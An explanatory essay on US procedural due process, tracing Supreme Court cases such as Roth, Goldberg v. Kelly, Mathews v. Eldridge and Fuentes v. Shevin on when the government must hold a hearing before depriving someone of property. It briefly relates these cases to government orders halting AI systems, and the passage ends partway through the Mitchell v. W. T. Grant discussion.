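# When the Supreme Court Requires a Hearing Before the Government Takes Something Away, and What That Means for Orders Halting AI Systems

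## What does the Constitution require before the government takes something away?

Due process is the US Constitution's guarantee that the government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. In most cases officials must tell people what they intend to do, and listen to their response, before they do it. Lawyers call the taking a deprivation, whether it is temporary, like a car held for a week, or permanent, like the loss of a house. A prior hearing gives people notice and a chance to respond before the deprivation takes effect, while a later hearing comes afterwards. Summary action is government action that takes effect before the affected party has had a say. Between 1970 and 1993 the Supreme Court required a prior hearing in cases involving welfare benefits, repossessed household goods, a lien on a home (a claim that ties up the property during a dispute),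 dismissal from a public job and the seizure of a house.

### Two clauses, two questions

The Constitution guarantees due process in two amendments. The Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, provides that no person shall be "deprived of life, liberty, or property, without due process ...". The Fourteenth Amendment puts the same restriction on the states, and therefore on their cities, school boards and public universities. Neither clause binds private parties. Courts read the two clauses together, so a ruling against a city welfare office can serve as authority in a dispute with a federal department.

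The courts have read these few words to mean that, as a general rule, the government must give people notice and an opportunity to be heard before depriving them of property. The US Supreme Court restated this rule in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made the same point in *Clement v. City of Glendale* (2008), writing that the government may not take property "like a thief in the night".

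A court first asks whether the person has a protected interest, meaning property or liberty that the clauses cover. If not, the Constitution requires no hearing, however much the decision harms the person. If so, the court then decides what procedure is due, and when.

### When a hope becomes property

Land, cash and cars are plainly property, but it is harder to say whether jobs, licences and benefits are. The leading case on that question is the US Supreme Court's *Board of Regents of State Colleges v. Roth* (1972). David Roth was hired to teach political science at Wisconsin State University-Oshkosh from 1 September 1968 to 30 June 1969. Under Wisconsin law a teacher gained tenure only after four years. During the winter the university's president told Roth that he would not be rehired for the following year, gave no reason and offered no hearing.

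The trial court weighed Roth's interest in keeping his job against the university's interest in acting without a hearing, found Roth's heavier, and ruled for him. An appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed because the lower courts had weighed these interests before deciding whether due process applied at all. That depends on the nature of the interest, and something can matter a great deal to a person without belonging to him. Once due process applies, weighing helps decide what kind of hearing the person should get.

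The Supreme Court held that a benefit counts as property only if a person has "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it". Needing or wanting the benefit is not enough, and neither is an expectation that only one side holds. The claim must come from a source other than the Constitution, such as a statute, a regulation, a contract or a settled understanding between the parties. Roth's terms of appointment entitled him to his salary until 30 June but did not provide for renewal, so he could only hope to keep his job after that date. A tenured colleague had a claim to continued employment, because Wisconsin law allowed the university to discharge tenured teachers only for cause and on written charges.

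A legislature can therefore create property without calling it that. When a statute sets out who qualifies for a benefit, the people who qualify have a claim to it, and officials can no longer treat the payment as a favour. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court had already rejected the argument that public assistance is a mere "privilege". A footnote in the opinion quotes the law professor Charles Reich, who observed that much modern security takes the form of entitlements, many of them from government, such as professional licences, airline routes, television channels and long-term defence contracts. People don't have to prove that they qualify before they can demand a hearing, because the hearing is their chance to prove it.

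Liberty, the other protected interest, covers more than freedom from jail. It includes the freedom to make contracts and to follow an ordinary occupation. Roth lost on this point too, because he lost only one job and remained free to look for another. The Court said the university would have owed him a chance to clear his name if it had accused him of dishonesty. It also said this would have been "a different case" if the state had barred him from every other public university.

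Three justices dissented. Roth had publicly criticised the university for suspending 94 Black students without determining individual guilt, and he alleged that this was the real reason it did not renew his contract. Justice William Douglas argued that non-renewal is effectively dismissal and can permanently damage a career. He added that without a statement of reasons and a chance to rebut them, a teacher can find out only by suing whether the university was punishing him for his speech. The objection is serious, because under the majority's rule a government that promises nothing can often avoid giving a hearing. The majority answered that due process protects what people have already acquired and does not help them acquire more.

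### Before or after

Once a protected interest is at stake, the timing of a hearing can matter as much as the hearing itself. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court repeated an older rule that a person must have the opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". A prior hearing can prevent a mistake. The official may have the wrong name or an out-of-date file, and the person affected is often best placed to point this out. A later hearing may bring out the same facts, but the loss has already occurred and the government can only try to repair it.

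Some losses are easy to make up for later. Edwin David paid $134.50 to recover his car after Los Angeles towed it from a no-parking spot. He asked for his money back because he thought trees had hidden the sign. The city gave him a hearing 27 days after the tow. In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), the US Supreme Court ruled that this was soon enough, because he had lost only the use of the money in the meantime, and the city said interest could compensate him for that. The Court noted that going without the car would have been more serious.

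Other losses are hard or impossible to repair. The Court explained in *Mathews* that a claim to a prior hearing rests on the proposition that a later hearing cannot give full relief. For any deprivation, it is useful to ask what the government could give back if it turned out to be wrong.

The government must normally hold a hearing before it takes something away, and it has to justify any exception. *Roth* limits exceptions to "extraordinary situations" in which a valid government interest justifies postponing the hearing. The Ninth Circuit gave a more practical list in *Clement*. Officials need not give notice in an emergency, when notice would defeat the purpose of the seizure, or when the interest at stake is small compared with the burden of giving notice. Lawyers call the first two kinds of urgency exigency, and the Supreme Court has allowed the immediate seizure of food unfit to eat,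 for example, on similar grounds. Even then, the government must hold a hearing before the loss becomes final.

"Hearing" is also a broad term. It can mean something close to a trial, with witnesses and cross-examination, or just a letter setting out the reasons and a chance to reply. The core requirement, in a phrase the Court adopted from Justice Felix Frankfurter, is "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

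### The three factors

How much procedure, then, and how early? For this courts use the Mathews test, named after the 1976 decision, in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits after an exchange of letters, with the full hearing to follow. A court weighs:

1. The private interest: what the person stands to lose, and for how long, if the government is wrong.
2. The risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it.
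3. The government's interest, which includes the purpose of the action and the money and staff time that more procedure would cost.

Put roughly as arithmetic, a further safeguard is due when

*harm from a wrongful deprivation × reduction in the risk of error > cost to the government and the public*

The justices wrote no such formula and assigned no numbers to the factors, so two judges can agree on every fact and still reach opposite results. But the rough version shows how the factors interact. A person with a great deal to lose may still have a weak claim to a fuller hearing if it would rarely change the result, and an inexpensive safeguard may be due even when the stakes are modest.

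Courts measure the risk of error across the general run of cases, so a procedure can be constitutional even if it produced a mistake for the person who sued. The Court also gives substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who designed the procedure. Both rules favour the government, but cost alone is never decisive.

The Court has changed how this weighing fits with the default rule. In *Roth*, it wrote that balancing affects only the form of the hearing, not the right to some form of hearing beforehand. But in *James Daniel Good* (1993), it used the three factors to decide whether a homeowner should have had any hearing before the seizure. It still presumed that a prior hearing was required and asked whether the factors justified an exception, so the government has to show why it could not wait.

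### One car, two answers

Virginia Clement lived in a residential hotel in Glendale, California, and kept a 1981 Cadillac in its parking lot with the hotel's permission. Nobody had driven the car for seven years, and she had filed the state certificate that excuses owners of unused cars from ordinary registration. The certificate did not cover cars in lots open to the public. A police officer believed the hotel's lot was open to the public and had the Cadillac towed without leaving a ticket or a note.

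Her private interest was weaker than most owners' because she was not using the car. She still faced the worry of finding it gone, a trip to the towing garage and a bill for towing and storage. The Ninth Circuit also saw little risk of mistaken tows, and it called the case close. But the government had little reason to tow the car without warning. The car was in nobody's way, and an officer patrolling the neighbourhood could easily have asked at the hotel desk or left a ticket on the windshield, then looked again a few days later. The court held that the police had to try to warn her before towing the car.

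If the same Cadillac were blocking a fire lane, Clement would have just as much to lose. The risk of error would be, if anything, lower, since anyone can see whether a car is blocking the lane. But the third factor would reverse the answer, because a ticket would leave the lane blocked until she happened to come back, and a fire could break out before then. The police could tow the car at once, and she could contest the tow later. The court named fire lanes, blocked driveways and cars in the path of traffic as conditions that can justify towing immediately.

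The example concerns a warning, which is less than a full prior hearing. In *David* the Supreme Court remarked that a hearing before every tow would be "impossible" if cities are to enforce their parking rules. A warning is still useful because the owner can respond by moving the car, registering it or telling the police they have made a mistake. In *Grimm v. City of Portland* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accordingly treated notice before a tow as "presumptively required", with exceptions for obstructions and for some repeat offenders who have already been properly warned.

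The government must also give adequate warning. Courts judge this separately from the three factors, by asking whether the notice was "reasonably calculated" to reach the person and let him object. When Andrew Grimm's case came back on appeal, the Ninth Circuit held in *Grimm v. City of Portland* (2025) that a slip Portland had left on his windshield two days before the tow was adequate, although he never saw it. The judges added that a parking ticket that did not mention towing would have been inadequate, as would a warning left only shortly before the tow.

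Clement won only on the principle, which shows that a later lawsuit is not always much of a substitute for advance notice. Her suit against the officer failed because no earlier decision had clearly established his duty to warn her, and her suit against the towing company failed because the company had relied in good faith on the police.

The same question now arises for AI halts, which are government orders to immediately stop training or using an AI model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to disable both models for every customer. This set off the criticism reported in AFP's *US order cutting access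 to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). A bipartisan bill, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm".

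## Why did welfare recipients win a hearing before their benefits stopped?

At the start of 1968, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments without warning. Some recipients found out from a letter, which said their benefits had ended and referred them to a pamphlet for their rights. Twenty recipients sued. Fourteen were on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which the states ran with federal money, and six were on Home Relief, New York's own programme for people who could not support themselves. The case reached the US Supreme Court as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), named after Jack Goldberg, the city's social services commissioner, and John Kelly, one of the recipients.

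Many of the disputes had little to do with how poor the person was. The city threatened to stop Altagracia Guzman's payments because she would not help it sue her estranged husband. It stopped Juan DeJesus's payments because he refused treatment for a drug addiction he said he did not have. At argument in the US Supreme Court, the recipients' lawyer, Lee Albert, described several more disputes. Kelly had disagreed with his caseworker about where he should live. Angela Velez had told her caseworker to leave during an argument over a special grant, and two weeks later she received a notice accusing her of concealing assets. It emerged at a later hearing that the accusation referred to her landlady's report that her husband had moved back in.

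### What New York offered

After the recipients sued, the state and the city introduced a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss it with that person. If the caseworker still wanted to stop the aid and a supervisor agreed, the city sent the recipient a letter giving its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could submit a written statement, with a lawyer's help if he had one. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once.

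The recipient could then ask for what New York called a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer, with witnesses, cross-examination and a record. If he won, he received everything the city had wrongly withheld. State rules called for the hearing within 10 working days of the request and a decision within 12 more, but officials conceded that they did not meet these deadlines. Albert put the real wait at four to eight months. The city's lawyer, John Loflin, said the state was working through a backlog with 12 hearing officers, up from eight recently. He did not deny that a destitute person could be hurt in the meantime.

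By the time the justices heard the case, the city accepted that the Constitution required some procedure before benefits stopped, and argued that it now provided enough. But recipients still could not speak to the official who made the final decision, or question the people who had informed on them. Antonio Soto's experience suggests how little the written review could achieve. The reason on his notice was "Failure to attend rehabilitation COC", which he did not understand. The reviewing official upheld the decision and called him a parasite who was playing a game. According to Albert, neither Soto nor his lawyer ever learned what the dispute was about.

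### Brennan's argument

The Court ruled 5–3 for the recipients. Justice William Brennan began the majority opinion by stating that due process applies to welfare, which the city did not contest. He supported this with the footnote that quotes Charles Reich on entitlements.

In *The New Property*, Reich (1964) described government as a "gigantic syphon" that draws in revenue and pours out wealth in many forms. One form was the New York taxi licence, which cost very little when the city first issued it but could sell for over $20,000 because the city had stopped issuing transferable ones. This kind of wealth was replacing savings and private customers for more and more Americans. Yet the law had often treated it as a privilege that officials could revoke without notice, and Reich feared the power this gave them over anyone who depended on it. He wanted the law to presume that a professional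 would keep his licence and a welfare recipient would keep his payments. He thought this protection was most urgent for benefits such as public assistance and unemployment pay, because people often lose their livelihoods through forces they cannot control.

*Brennan's Best or the Court's Worst?*, published in Law & Liberty, argues that Reich's category wrongly groups welfare with things like stock options and private pensions, which were already property under the common law. It adds that Brennan drew support from First Amendment cases, where the right does not depend on having any property. This is a fair complaint about a short passage, but it would not have changed the result, since both sides agreed that due process applied. Two years later, in *Roth*, the Court explained more fully when a benefit counts as property.

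That left the question of how much procedure was due, and when. Brennan weighed the loss a recipient might suffer against the government's interest in deciding summarily. He cited a case from the year before, in which the Court had required a hearing before a creditor could freeze part of a worker's wages, but his main reason was particular to welfare. Welfare pays for food, clothing, housing and medical care, so an eligible recipient whom officials cut off by mistake may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Albert had given the justices the examples of Velez and another plaintiff, Esther Lett, who had gone through eviction, overcrowding, handouts and treatment for dysentery while they waited for their hearings. Lett had also fainted in a welfare centre while waiting for an emergency food grant, and back pay could not make up for such hardships.

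Need also makes a mistake harder to correct, because a person who has to find food and somewhere to sleep is in a poor position to argue with a welfare department. Brennan added that welfare departments had trouble reaching correct decisions, but he gave no figure, and the lawyers had disagreed about what the figures meant. Albert said that people who got a hearing won between 25 and 51 per cent of the time, and that only about 50 of the city's 10,000 terminations a month reached a fair hearing. Justice Potter Stewart replied that this might mean the city was nearly always right, but Albert thought it meant that most people gave up.

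Brennan then counted part of the government's own interest in the recipient's favor. The state pays welfare so that poor people can live and take part in the life of the community, and it defeats its own purpose when it mistakenly cuts off someone who qualifies.

The city's competing interest was in saving money and staff time. Most people accept termination without a challenge, so the city could save both by stopping payments first and hearing the few objectors later. Brennan conceded that prior hearings would cost more, and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime because they couldn't repay it. But the city could reduce the expense by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well, and he concluded that the remaining cost did not outweigh the danger to people who qualified.

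### What the hearing had to contain

Because a full fair hearing would still follow, the earlier one had a single job, which was to test whether the department had valid grounds for stopping the money. It had to include:

- notice in good time, with detailed reasons
- a chance to present evidence and arguments in person to whoever was deciding
- a chance to confront and cross-examine opposing witnesses
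- the recipient's own lawyer, if he wanted one, though the state did not have to supply one
- an impartial decision-maker who had taken no part in the decision under review
- a decision resting only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, with a statement of the reasons and the evidence relied on.

The Court did not require a complete record or a full written opinion. It accepted seven days' notice as a general rule. A state that kept paying until the fair hearing would need to hold only one hearing.

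New York's procedure failed because recipients could respond only in writing or through their caseworker. Most recipients, Brennan wrote, lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. A recipient writing a letter also can't see which point is troubling the official and respond to it. Written statements are a poor way to find out who is telling the truth, which is often the issue in welfare cases. At a hearing, Velez might have asked her landlady exactly what she had seen. The city couldn't rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side either, since the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence for ending the benefits. Brennan left open whether written responses might be enough where nobody disputes the facts.

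### Who could be made to wait

Brennan limited his reasoning. He called the danger of losing the means to live the "crucial factor", and said it was absent for the blacklisted government contractor, the dismissed public employee, the taxpayer refused an exemption and "virtually anyone else whose governmental entitlements are ended". He accepted that the government may end some benefits without first holding this kind of hearing.

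Brennan's tenth footnote lists summary actions that he left undisturbed. It opens with an appeals court's rule that officials may act first and hold a hearing later when the public faces harm and they can reasonably regard the private interest as less important. The examples include seizures of mislabelled vitamins and of food unfit to eat, wartime price controls, the suspension of an exemption from stock registration, and the disqualification of a contractor from government business. Brennan also cited a case in which the government, managing its own military affairs, dismissed a public employee without a hearing.

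The Court was much more cautious about contractors than Reich, who wanted fair procedure for every kind of government-created wealth. He had cited a 1962 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States that the government give a firm notice, reasons and a trial-type hearing before barring it from contracts. Brennan said only that one reason for a prior hearing is missing when the government blacklists a contractor, which left open whether another reason could be enough. He mentioned dismissed public employees in the same sentence, and the Court still required a prior hearing for many of them in *Loudermill* in 1985.

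### The dissents, and what followed

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, accused the majority of writing its own sense of fairness into the Constitution. He did not see how the government's promise of charity could be the property of someone it believed ineligible. He pointed out that in ordinary law, a person who thinks he owes nothing can stop paying and leave the other side to sue. He knew of no other rule that made someone keep paying a claimant who could never return the money.

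Black also predicted that recipients would next demand a full court review before their payments stopped, and then free lawyers, because a court that weighed survival against the government's money would always favour the recipient. He thought the government, unable to remove people quickly, would then investigate applicants exhaustively before granting them benefits. He expected that many needy people would "never get on the rolls", or would remain destitute while officials decided.

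Chief Justice Warren Burger set out his objections in a companion case, the US Supreme Court's *Wheeler v. Montgomery* (1970), in which the majority struck down California's procedure for stopping old-age benefits. He noted that federal officials had already issued rules, due to take effect in July 1970, that would continue AFDC payments until after a fair hearing and provide free lawyers. He would have waited, because officials can revise a regulation that proves too expensive, while a constitutional ruling is much harder to undo. This was a good point about AFDC, but the rules did not cover New York's Home Relief, and Brennan had noted that the Court would have had to answer the constitutional question for that programme anyway. Stewart found the case close and dissented in a single sentence.

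The escalation Black feared did not go very far. Two months later, in *Daniel v. Goliday*, the Court declined to extend the ruling to benefit reductions, although federal regulations then did, according to Legal Aid History's *Wheeler v. Montgomery (1970)*. Free lawyers did not become standard at New York's hearings, and decades later Loffredo was still arguing in *Gideon Meets Goldberg* that their absence made the hearings less accurate and less fair.

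ESCR-Net's *Goldberg v. Kelly et al* reports that New York City changed its procedures, though perhaps never completely, and that by 1990 the state was holding 800 hearings every working day. That is roughly 200,000 a year, so the dissenters had reason to worry about the burden. The number of hearings does not test Black's prediction about admissions, however. That would require comparing how long applicants waited, and how many were rejected, before and after 1970. Even then, it would be hard to separate the ruling's effect from the effects of other changes legislatures were making to welfare.

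It's also unclear how much the hearings protected people. *Revisiting the Promise of Kelly v. Goldberg in the Era of Welfare Reform*, an ethnographic study, found that some judges used the hearings to catch agency errors, while others acted as "super bureaucrats" who cared more about whether recipients had followed procedure than whether they were in need. The law review article *A New New Property* goes further, concluding that procedural rights have done little for people on low incomes, who have also lived through repeated cuts to the programmes. Legislatures can still make the rules harsher, even if hearings make officials follow them.

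### Eldridge's letters

In 1976 the Court had to decide whether disabled workers should get the same hearing as welfare recipients. Eldridge had qualified for Social Security disability benefits in 1968 because of chronic anxiety and a back strain, and doctors later found that he had diabetes. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. It then told him in a letter that it thought his disability had ended, and why. He could send more evidence, but he replied that the agency already had enough to show he was disabled, and that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back. His benefits stopped after July.

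Eldridge sued, relying entirely on *Goldberg*, and won in two courts, but the US Supreme Court reversed 6–2 in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. He had already had a limited hearing in writing. The Court refused him the prior oral hearing that *Goldberg* required, though he could have one later before an administrative law judge (an official who decides cases inside an agency).

Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), relied first on the fact that disability benefits don't depend on financial need. A disabled worker may have savings, a pension, private insurance or a working spouse, while welfare recipients by definition have almost nothing besides their benefits. Powell admitted that the difference "can be overstated". A dismissed employee can look for temporary work, but someone too disabled to work generally can't. In 1965,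 disabled workers' families had a median income of $2,836 and median holdings of $940 in cash, stocks and bonds. By the time of the opinion, workers who lost their benefits waited more than a year for a decision after an oral hearing. Powell still thought disabled workers were probably less desperate on the whole than welfare recipients, and that those who fell below subsistence could turn to food stamps or other assistance.

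He also thought an oral hearing would add less. Welfare cases often turn on whether someone is telling the truth, while disability cases usually turn on medical reports, X-rays and laboratory tests. Doctors can explain these perfectly well in writing. The agency sent a summary of its evidence, and the worker's representative could read the whole file, so the worker knew what he had to answer. (He could not read the medical reports himself, a restriction that Powell called "curious".)

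Eldridge's supporters questioned the reliability of the written procedure because 58.6 per cent of those who appealed after reconsideration, the agency's own second look, succeeded. Powell replied that the reversal rate should be calculated from all denials, including those that nobody appealed, which made it 12.2 per cent. About three quarters of these reversals came on reconsideration, which typically took two months. Without them, the rate was 3.3 per cent.

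Assuming that these figures cover the same cases, of every 1,000 people whom the agency refused or cut off, about 90 won on reconsideration. About 56 appealed further, and 33 of them won. The other 850 or so never got that far. The figures cannot show whether the agency was right about those 850, the 
question Stewart and Albert had argued over in *Goldberg*. Neither 58.6 nor 3.3 per cent is an error rate, because the first covers only people determined enough to go on, and the second counts everyone who gave up as having deserved to lose.

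Powell also discounted the high figure because workers could add new evidence at any stage, and doctors carried out fresh examinations in 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases. A reversal might therefore reflect only the new evidence. He also counted the government's costs, which included more hearings and the benefits paid in the meantime. If payments continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one, and some of the money might come from funds for people who deserved benefits.

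### How far the distinction holds

Powell's argument about need works for the typical worker but much less well for the poorest. Brennan, dissenting, called it speculative to say that disabled workers would suffer only a limited loss. After Eldridge's payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on his home and creditors took back the furniture, so he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. If protection depends on the danger of losing the means to live, it is hard to see why Eldridge should have had less of it than Velez or Lett.

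Powell answered that a procedure has to suit the typical case. That is reasonable for an agency with millions of beneficiaries, provided that something protects the exceptions. Supplemental Security Income, a welfare programme, protected some of them. It used the same definition of disability and offered an oral hearing before it stopped paying, and about 480,000 of the roughly 2 million disabled workers on these benefits also received it. So some of the poorest could argue the medical question in person while they still had money coming in. But this did not help a worker who lived on disability benefits alone and became destitute only when they stopped. He could not then get Supplemental Security Income either, because the agency no longer considered him disabled under the shared definition.

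The distinction between kinds of evidence holds up better. Cross-examination may well change the result when a landlady has testified about who was living in an apartment, but it usually won't when the evidence is a blood test. Some disability cases, however, depend on more than test results. The agency had to decide whether a man of Eldridge's age, education and experience could do any substantial work available in the national economy, and it had to assess his anxiety as well as his back. Powell thought written evidence was enough for all of this. The 58.6 per cent figure suggests that the later stages often brought out something the first decision had missed, but it does not show whether the oral hearing or new medical evidence was responsible. If it was the medical evidence, an earlier examination would have helped these workers more than an earlier hearing.

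## Why could creditors not have goods seized first and argued over later?

In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court required a hearing because people could lose the means to live. But in a series of debt cases that began a year earlier, the Court came to protect people who stood to lose much less. Due process does not bind private creditors, but a creditor who has a court clerk freeze a worker's pay, or sends a sheriff to collect her stove, is using the power of the state.

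### Half a pay packet

A lender called Family Finance sued a Wisconsin worker named Sniadach for $420 it claimed she owed on a promissory note. It also began a garnishment, which freezes money that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, owes the debtor. Wisconsin let creditors do this before they had proved the debt. The creditor's lawyer only had to get a summons from a court clerk and serve it on the employer. Sniadach's employer was holding $63.18 of her wages. It paid her half and kept the other $31.59, which she would recover if the lawsuit ever came to trial and she won.

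In the US Supreme Court's *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.* (1969), Justice William Douglas wrote that the state should have given a worker notice and a hearing before her wages were garnished. He called wages "a specialized type of property". The part of her wages that Wisconsin let a worker keep was generally too small to support her for even a week, and employers had often fired workers over garnishments until Congress prohibited it in 1968. This gave creditors enormous leverage. To get her pay released, a worker would agree to pay the creditor's collection fees, either directly or as part of a new payment schedule, and some of the debts were fraudulent. A later hearing would do little for a worker who had already settled because she could not wait for it.

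Black dissented alone. He calculated that interest on $31.59, even at 10 per cent a year, would be about $3, and he pointed out that Sniadach had not denied owing the money. He thought Douglas's arguments were reasons for a legislature to change the law, not for a court to strike it down. Justice John Harlan, who voted with Douglas, answered that she had lost the use of her wages until the lawsuit ended, which was not trivial. Harlan thought the hearing should test whether the creditor's claim was at least probably valid.

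The ruling left unclear whether it protected property in general or only wages. According to *Attachment and Garnishment*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, the Wisconsin court had relied on a 1929 decision that let creditors tie up land and stock before judgment. Douglas did not overrule that decision but said wages were different. Lower courts then disagreed about how far his reasoning extended.

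### A stove and a stereo

Margarita Fuentes of Florida bought a gas stove and a service policy from the Firestone Tire and Rubber Company, agreeing to pay in monthly instalments. A few months later she bought a stereo on the same terms. The stove and stereo cost about $500 together, plus more than $100 for financing. Firestone remained the legal owner until she finished paying, but she had the right to keep and use the goods unless she defaulted. She paid for more than a year. When she had only about $200 left to pay, she and Firestone disagreed over the servicing of the stove, and Firestone claimed that she was refusing to pay the rest.

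Firestone sued her in a small claims court and at the same time obtained a writ of replevin, a court order for the sheriff to seize specific goods from someone accused of holding them wrongfully. The company filled in the blanks on standard forms, which had to state that it was entitled to the goods but not why. A clerk signed and stamped them. Later that day, before she had received the summons, a deputy sheriff and a Firestone agent went to her home and took the stove and the stereo. If she had refused to hand them over, Florida law would have required the deputy to break in.

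Florida gave buyers some protection. The seller had to post a bond (a guarantee of payment) for double the value of the goods, to cover the buyer's losses if the seller lost the case. The sheriff was supposed to keep the goods for three days, during which the buyer could recover them by posting her own bond for double their value. If the deputy had valued the used stove and stereo at $300, for example, Fuentes would have needed a $600 bond to get back goods on which she owed $200. She said nobody told her about this option and the deputy gave everything to the Firestone agent at once. She also said that no defendant had used it in 442 such cases in Dade County's small claims courts in 1969.

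Pennsylvania's law was even looser. An applicant could have goods seized by swearing to their value and posting a bond, without suing anyone or even stating that he was entitled to them. The person who lost the goods had to go to court to get a hearing. Three of the four people who challenged this law had bought household goods on credit. The fourth, Rosa Washington, was in a custody dispute with her former husband, a deputy sheriff. He knew the replevin forms from his work and used them to have their son's clothes, furniture and toys seized.

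In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the US Supreme Court took the Florida and Pennsylvania cases together and ruled 4–3 against both states. Stewart, who had dissented in *Goldberg*, wrote the majority opinion. Powell and William Rehnquist, who had joined the Court after oral argument, took no part.

### Why the sellers had to wait

Stewart reasoned that neither returning the stove later nor paying damages could undo a wrongful seizure, even if the loss was brief. The Court held that any significant taking of property is a deprivation, whether it lasts three days or fifty, and that its length affects only the kind of hearing required. The buyer could recover the goods by posting a bond, but that did not change the result, because the buyer had to give up other property to pay for it.

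Fuentes had a right to a hearing even though Firestone still owned the stove, because her contract let her keep and use it and she had paid a good deal for that right. Like welfare recipients, she could demand a hearing without first showing that she would win.

The lower courts had upheld both laws partly because they considered wages and welfare absolute necessities, but not stoves, stereos and beds. Stewart replied that the Fourteenth Amendment protects "property" in general. In 1971 the Court had required a hearing before a state suspended a driver's licence, even though many people can live without one. He added that a bed or a stove may be as essential to a decent home as a licence is to earning a living, and that judges should not decide which of a family's purchases deserve protection.

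This was a generous reading of two opinions that had stressed how special wages were and how desperate welfare recipients were. Stewart answered in a footnote that *Goldberg* was mainly about what form the hearing should take, and that need was relevant to that question. The facts partly support him, since by then New York was offering a written review before it stopped payments. His distinction also fits *Mathews*, decided four years later, in which Eldridge was refused a prior oral hearing but could reply in writing, which Fuentes could not do.

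The sellers argued that they had little reason to make false claims, because they had to post a bond and would owe damages if they lost. Stewart thought these requirements tested "no more than the strength of the applicant's own belief in his rights". People in a dispute are often confident enough to risk money on a claim that turns out to be wrong, which is why courts normally listen to both sides. He thought the bond might not test even the seller's confidence if the buyer was poor, knew little about the law and was unlikely to fight back.

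The sellers could not rely on history either. Medieval tenants used replevin to get back goods that a landlord had taken. A landlord could stop the process by claiming to own the goods, and from the fourteenth century a sheriff would then quickly decide who owned them. A creditor who wanted the state's help in getting goods from a debtor had to win his case first.

Firestone's contract allowed it to "take back the merchandise" if Fuentes defaulted. Stewart held that she had not agreed to give up a hearing, because this small print gave Firestone a right to the goods but set out no process for enforcing it. He contrasted her contract with one from earlier that year, in which the Court had upheld a waiver that two corporations had negotiated and their lawyers had drafted.

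The Court still allowed seizure before a hearing in "extraordinary situations," but only when the seizure was directly necessary to serve an important public interest, there was a special need for speed, and a government official had decided, under a narrowly drawn statute, that the particular seizure was necessary and justified. Private debt collection did not qualify. Seizing contaminated food protects the public, but these seizures benefited the seller. Both laws covered every buyer, including those who were not at all likely to hide or damage the goods. No official examined the seller's claim before the state took the goods, so in practice the seller decided whether a seizure was necessary.

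Stewart accepted that creditors could still have goods seized before final judgment if they first showed at a hearing that their claim was probably valid. He left the details of that hearing to legislatures. He did not think the ordinary burden of holding hearings could ever outweigh the right to one. He also expected that burden to be modest, because many buyers who had no defence would not ask for a hearing.

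### White's objections

Justice Byron White, joined by Burger and Justice Harry Blackmun, thought the majority had looked at the dispute only from the buyer's side. Until the buyer finishes paying, the seller also has an interest in the goods, and early on it may be the larger one. A stove loses value with use, so if the buyer stops paying but keeps cooking on it, the seller's security shrinks every month. White thought a buyer who wanted to keep the goods during the case should at least have to keep making payments, to the court if not to the seller.

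He also doubted that mistakes were common. He wrote that a buyer has either defaulted or she hasn't, and that a shop has good reason not to invent defaults because it makes more money from a completed sale than from a used stove. In a footnote he added facts that weakened the case for a hearing. Fuentes had formally agreed that she was in default when Firestone sued, and Firestone had been sending her notices for months. A federal court had ordered the return of Washington's property but cancelled the order after finding that she and her lawyer had given an incorrect account.

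These are good points about large retailers and simple defaults. But Fuentes also argued that Florida law excused her from paying because Firestone had failed to repair serious defects in the stove. If she was right, the default did not settle who should have the stove. Firestone could have been wrong about this in good faith, and its incentive to complete the sale would not have corrected the mistake. The incentives White described also did not protect against someone like Washington's former husband, who was not selling anything.

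White predicted that the ruling would change little, because creditors could write clearer waivers into their contracts, or give a few days' notice and then briefly show that the buyer had defaulted. He also warned that credit might become scarcer or more expensive. Hearings that creditors could satisfy so easily would probably add little to the price of a stove, although even a small cost is wasteful if the hearings rarely change the result. Neither side had figures on how often sellers were wrong or how hearings would affect the price of credit.

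### Mitchell's refrigerator

White soon wrote for a majority in a case from New Orleans. In February 1972 the retailer W. T. Grant sued Lawrence Mitchell there for $574.17, the overdue balance on a refrigerator, a range, a stereo and a washing machine. The company asked for a writ of sequestration, which in Louisiana lets a court officer take disputed goods and hold them during the lawsuit. A judge signed the order without telling Mitchell.

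In the transcript of the US Supreme Court's *Lawrence Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Company* (1973), Mitchell's lawyer, Robert Hobbs, said that courts in more than 29 states had relied on *Sniadach* and *Fuentes* in over 60 decisions striking down similar laws. Grant's lawyer, Thomas O'Sullivan, argued only that Louisiana's procedure was different enough to be upheld, and did not ask the Court to overrule *Fuentes*.

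The Court agreed with him, 5–4, in the US Supreme Court's *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974). White relied on four safeguards that Florida and Pennsylvania had lacked or had provided only in part:

- A judge had to authorise the seizure, at least in New Orleans. Clerks could do it elsewhere in Louisiana.
- The creditor had to swear to specific facts that showed what the buyer owed and why the creditor was entitled to the writ.
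- The creditor had to post a bond, $1,125 in this case, to cover the buyer's losses if the seizure turned out to be wrongful. The buyer could recover his lawyer's fees and even compensation for humiliation.
- The buyer could ask for a hearing immediately after the seizure, and the court had to cancel the writ unless the creditor proved its grounds.

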